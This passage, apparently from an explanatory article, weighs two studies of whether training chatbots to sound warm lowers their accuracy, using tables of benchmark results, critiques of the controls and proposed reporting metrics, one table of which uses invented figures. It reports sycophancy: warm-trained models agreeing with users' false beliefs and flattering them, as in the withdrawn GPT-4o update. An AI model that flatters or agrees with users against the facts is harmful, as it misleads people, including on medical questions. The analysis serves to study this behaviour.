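To test this, the team took 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies. Another used warm rewrites based on the Oxford team's instructions. The third adapted the tone to the message, with direct replies to factual questions, firm ones to mistaken claims, professional ones on medical or legal matters, and warm ones to people seeking support. The team then trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the first two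 versions.

| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original replies | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original replies | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

On the first three tests, which the Oxford team also used, warm training lowered the models' accuracy by about 6 points on average, close to the 7 points the Oxford team found. Training on the original replies lowered it by about the same amount, so the warm rewriting added nothing to the loss in these models.

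Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones. This is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence about warmth and factual accuracy because Llama's score on this test depends heavily on the instructions. A warm prompt alone raised the untrained model's score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt encouraged it to work through the problem. The Oxford team also found that warm training didn't lower Llama-8B's GSM8K score, but the two studies agree only on that model. None of the Oxford team's five models did noticeably worse, whereas DeepSeek-R1 lost 23 points in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

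### Weighing the two studies

Shi and colleagues do not discuss the cold control, which partly answers their objection. If training on ShareGPT conversations always lowered accuracy, the cold models should have lost accuracy too, and mostly they didn't. But cold replies aren't neutral. If fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy by 6 points and learning to answer directly raised it by 6, the cold model would look unharmed, and comparing it with the warm model would make warmth seem to cause a loss that came from fine-tuning. This is a serious possibility because cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7 points.

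The Oxford team also didn't run the control on Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, or on Llama-8B, the only model both teams tested. For GPT-4o, they had to use a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training, so the two runs differed in more than style.

Shi and colleagues' control has a different weakness. The original ShareGPT replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, whereas a model had rewritten the warm replies. If rewriting also made the replies clearer or better organised, the improvement could offset some of the harm from warmth. A fairer control would have the same model rewrite every reply without changing its tone.

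Their training also probably did more general damage. The models were trained on about five times as many conversations in total as the Oxford team's, at twice the learning rate used for that team's open models. All three were small, and small models may lose abilities more easily, as Llama-8B did on MMLU in the Oxford study. DeepSeek-R1 was designed to reason at length before answering. ShareGPT replies don't include such reasoning, so training on them may have weakened it and caused some of the model's large losses.

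The tests differ too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of MedQA and TruthfulQA, which leave a model less room to soften or blur its answer than the Oxford team's open questions do. The sycophancy test in Shi and colleagues' study covers opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, where there is often no correct answer. The untrained models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so there was little room for an increase.

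They did test the effect of emotion with EmoFact, a benchmark that adds sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. Emotional wording lowered accuracy on a test of medical reasoning by 14 points for the Llama model without warmth training, but by only 4 points for a warm-trained version. This is some evidence against the idea that warmth training makes models more sensitive to users' emotions. But that version was trained on a different set of examples, and the team didn't run EmoFact on the models trained on ShareGPT, so the Oxford team's finding about sad users with false beliefs remains largely untested by anyone else.

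#### Warmth without fine-tuning

Some of the best evidence that warmth itself can lower accuracy comes from Shi and colleagues' own prompt experiments. A prompt changes a model's tone without training, so the training data can't explain a drop in accuracy. Shi's team compared a prompt asking for plain, accurate answers with the Oxford team's warm prompt, and with one asking for warmth only on emotional topics.

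| Model and test | Plain prompt | Warm prompt | Warm on emotional topics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 73% | 62% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 66% | 69% | 70% |
| Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama-8B, MedQA | 55% | 43% | 62% |

Friendlier wording may again explain some of the drop on TriviaQA, where GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points, but it can't easily explain Llama's losses on the other two tests, which are multiple choice. The prompts differ in length and detail as well as warmth, but the selective prompt mostly avoided the losses, so the problem seems to be applying warmth to every message.

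The Oxford team also tried prompting models to be warm, which reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. Llama-70B became 4 points more accurate on plain questions.

In Shi and colleagues' training results, uniformly warm models also scored lower on the honesty test MASK than models trained to adapt their tone. They trained each of the three models on ShareGPT and on a second dataset, and the warm version scored lower in all six cases, by 3 to 29 points. The smaller differences could be chance, since MASK has only 125 items. The firm replies may also have corrected users more explicitly, so they may have differed in content as well as tone. On ShareGPT, though, the warm versions were more honest than those trained on the original replies.

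The second dataset gave the most encouraging result for developers who want a warm chatbot. It has 4,803 examples, mostly of tasks like those in the tests, such as mathematics, medicine and responding to false claims. Warm training on these examples lowered the models' scores by at most 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The team didn't train a tone-neutral version for comparison, and the models also had less training because the dataset was smaller. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn a warm style with little loss of factual accuracy if its training examples include similar tasks to those in the tests.

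Together, the studies make it likely that fine-tuning on loosely related conversations can lower a small model's accuracy whatever the tone, and that warmth applied to every message can lower it further in some models. Shi and colleagues go too far in saying that warmth is not the root cause, because their prompting results show losses with no fine-tuning at all. But the Oxford team can't attribute the full 7 points to warmth without a neutral control on the same models.

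If a company fine-tunes a chatbot to be warm and it then gives more wrong medical answers, a higher empathy score doesn't make up for those errors to users, whether the warmth or the training process caused them. The developer still needs to know the cause to choose a remedy, which could be better-matched training examples, less warmth on factual questions, or both.

### When users prefer the fault

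Asking users which chatbot they prefer may not reveal a loss of accuracy. A study published in *Science* in 2026 found that people preferred sycophantic advice. If a developer checks a scorer against such preferences, the scorer can match them perfectly and still reward a chatbot for telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that changes to a chatbot's personality can cause this kind of problem in real products. The case shows that user approval can mislead a developer, though it doesn't show how much of the problem came from warmth.

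This may also help to explain the Oxford results. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies during a model's original training may reward warmth over correctness. The model may also learn from text written by people, who often soften or withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In either case, the model would already associate warmth with agreement, and fine-tuning on warm replies could strengthen that association even if every example was accurate.

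### What to report beside an empathy score

A developer who reports that training made a chatbot more empathetic should report in as much detail how the training affected its accuracy. The table shows an example with invented figures. The "neutral" model was fine-tuned in the same way as the warm one, but on replies that a model had rewritten without making them warmer.

| Measure | Original | Neutral | Warm |
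|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy score, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| Wrong answers when the user is sad | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Wrong answers when the user is sad and suggests a wrong answer | 17% | 21% | 32% |
| Disagreement when the user suggests the right answer | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Questions the model declined to answer | 4% | 4% | 1% |

On plain questions, the warm model's error rate is 6 points higher than the original's. The neutral model shows half of that increase, so that half probably comes from fine-tuning itself. When users are sad, the gap between the warm and neutral models grows from 3 points to 7.

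To measure sycophancy, the developer should subtract the errors that the model makes anyway:

effect of a false belief = error rate with the false belief − error rate without it

For sad users, this is 4 points in the original model, 5 in the neutral one and 9 in the warm one. The fifth row shows whether a model scores well only because it contradicts everyone.

The last row is there because a change in how often a model declines to answer can distort its error rate. In the Oxford study, the original Llama-70B declined to answer medical questions 633 times and the warm version only 50 times. The team excluded these refusals from its error rates. If the original model had declined mainly the hardest questions, part of the warm model's higher error rate would come from attempting them. Publishing the refusal rate with the error rate lets readers judge this.

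All the models should answer the same questions, because a paired comparison can detect smaller changes. Suppose that out of 500 questions, the warm model gets 40 wrong that the original got right, and 15 right that the original got wrong. The net loss is 25 questions, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8 points. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would include zero, and the developer couldn't tell whether accuracy had fallen.

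The questions should resemble what users ask, even though trivia is easier to mark. A chatbot for new parents, for example, should be tested on questions about fever and feeding, including some from frightened parents who already believe the wrong answer. For questions without an answer key, such as those about relationships, trained raters can record how often the chatbot agrees with the user about who is to blame.
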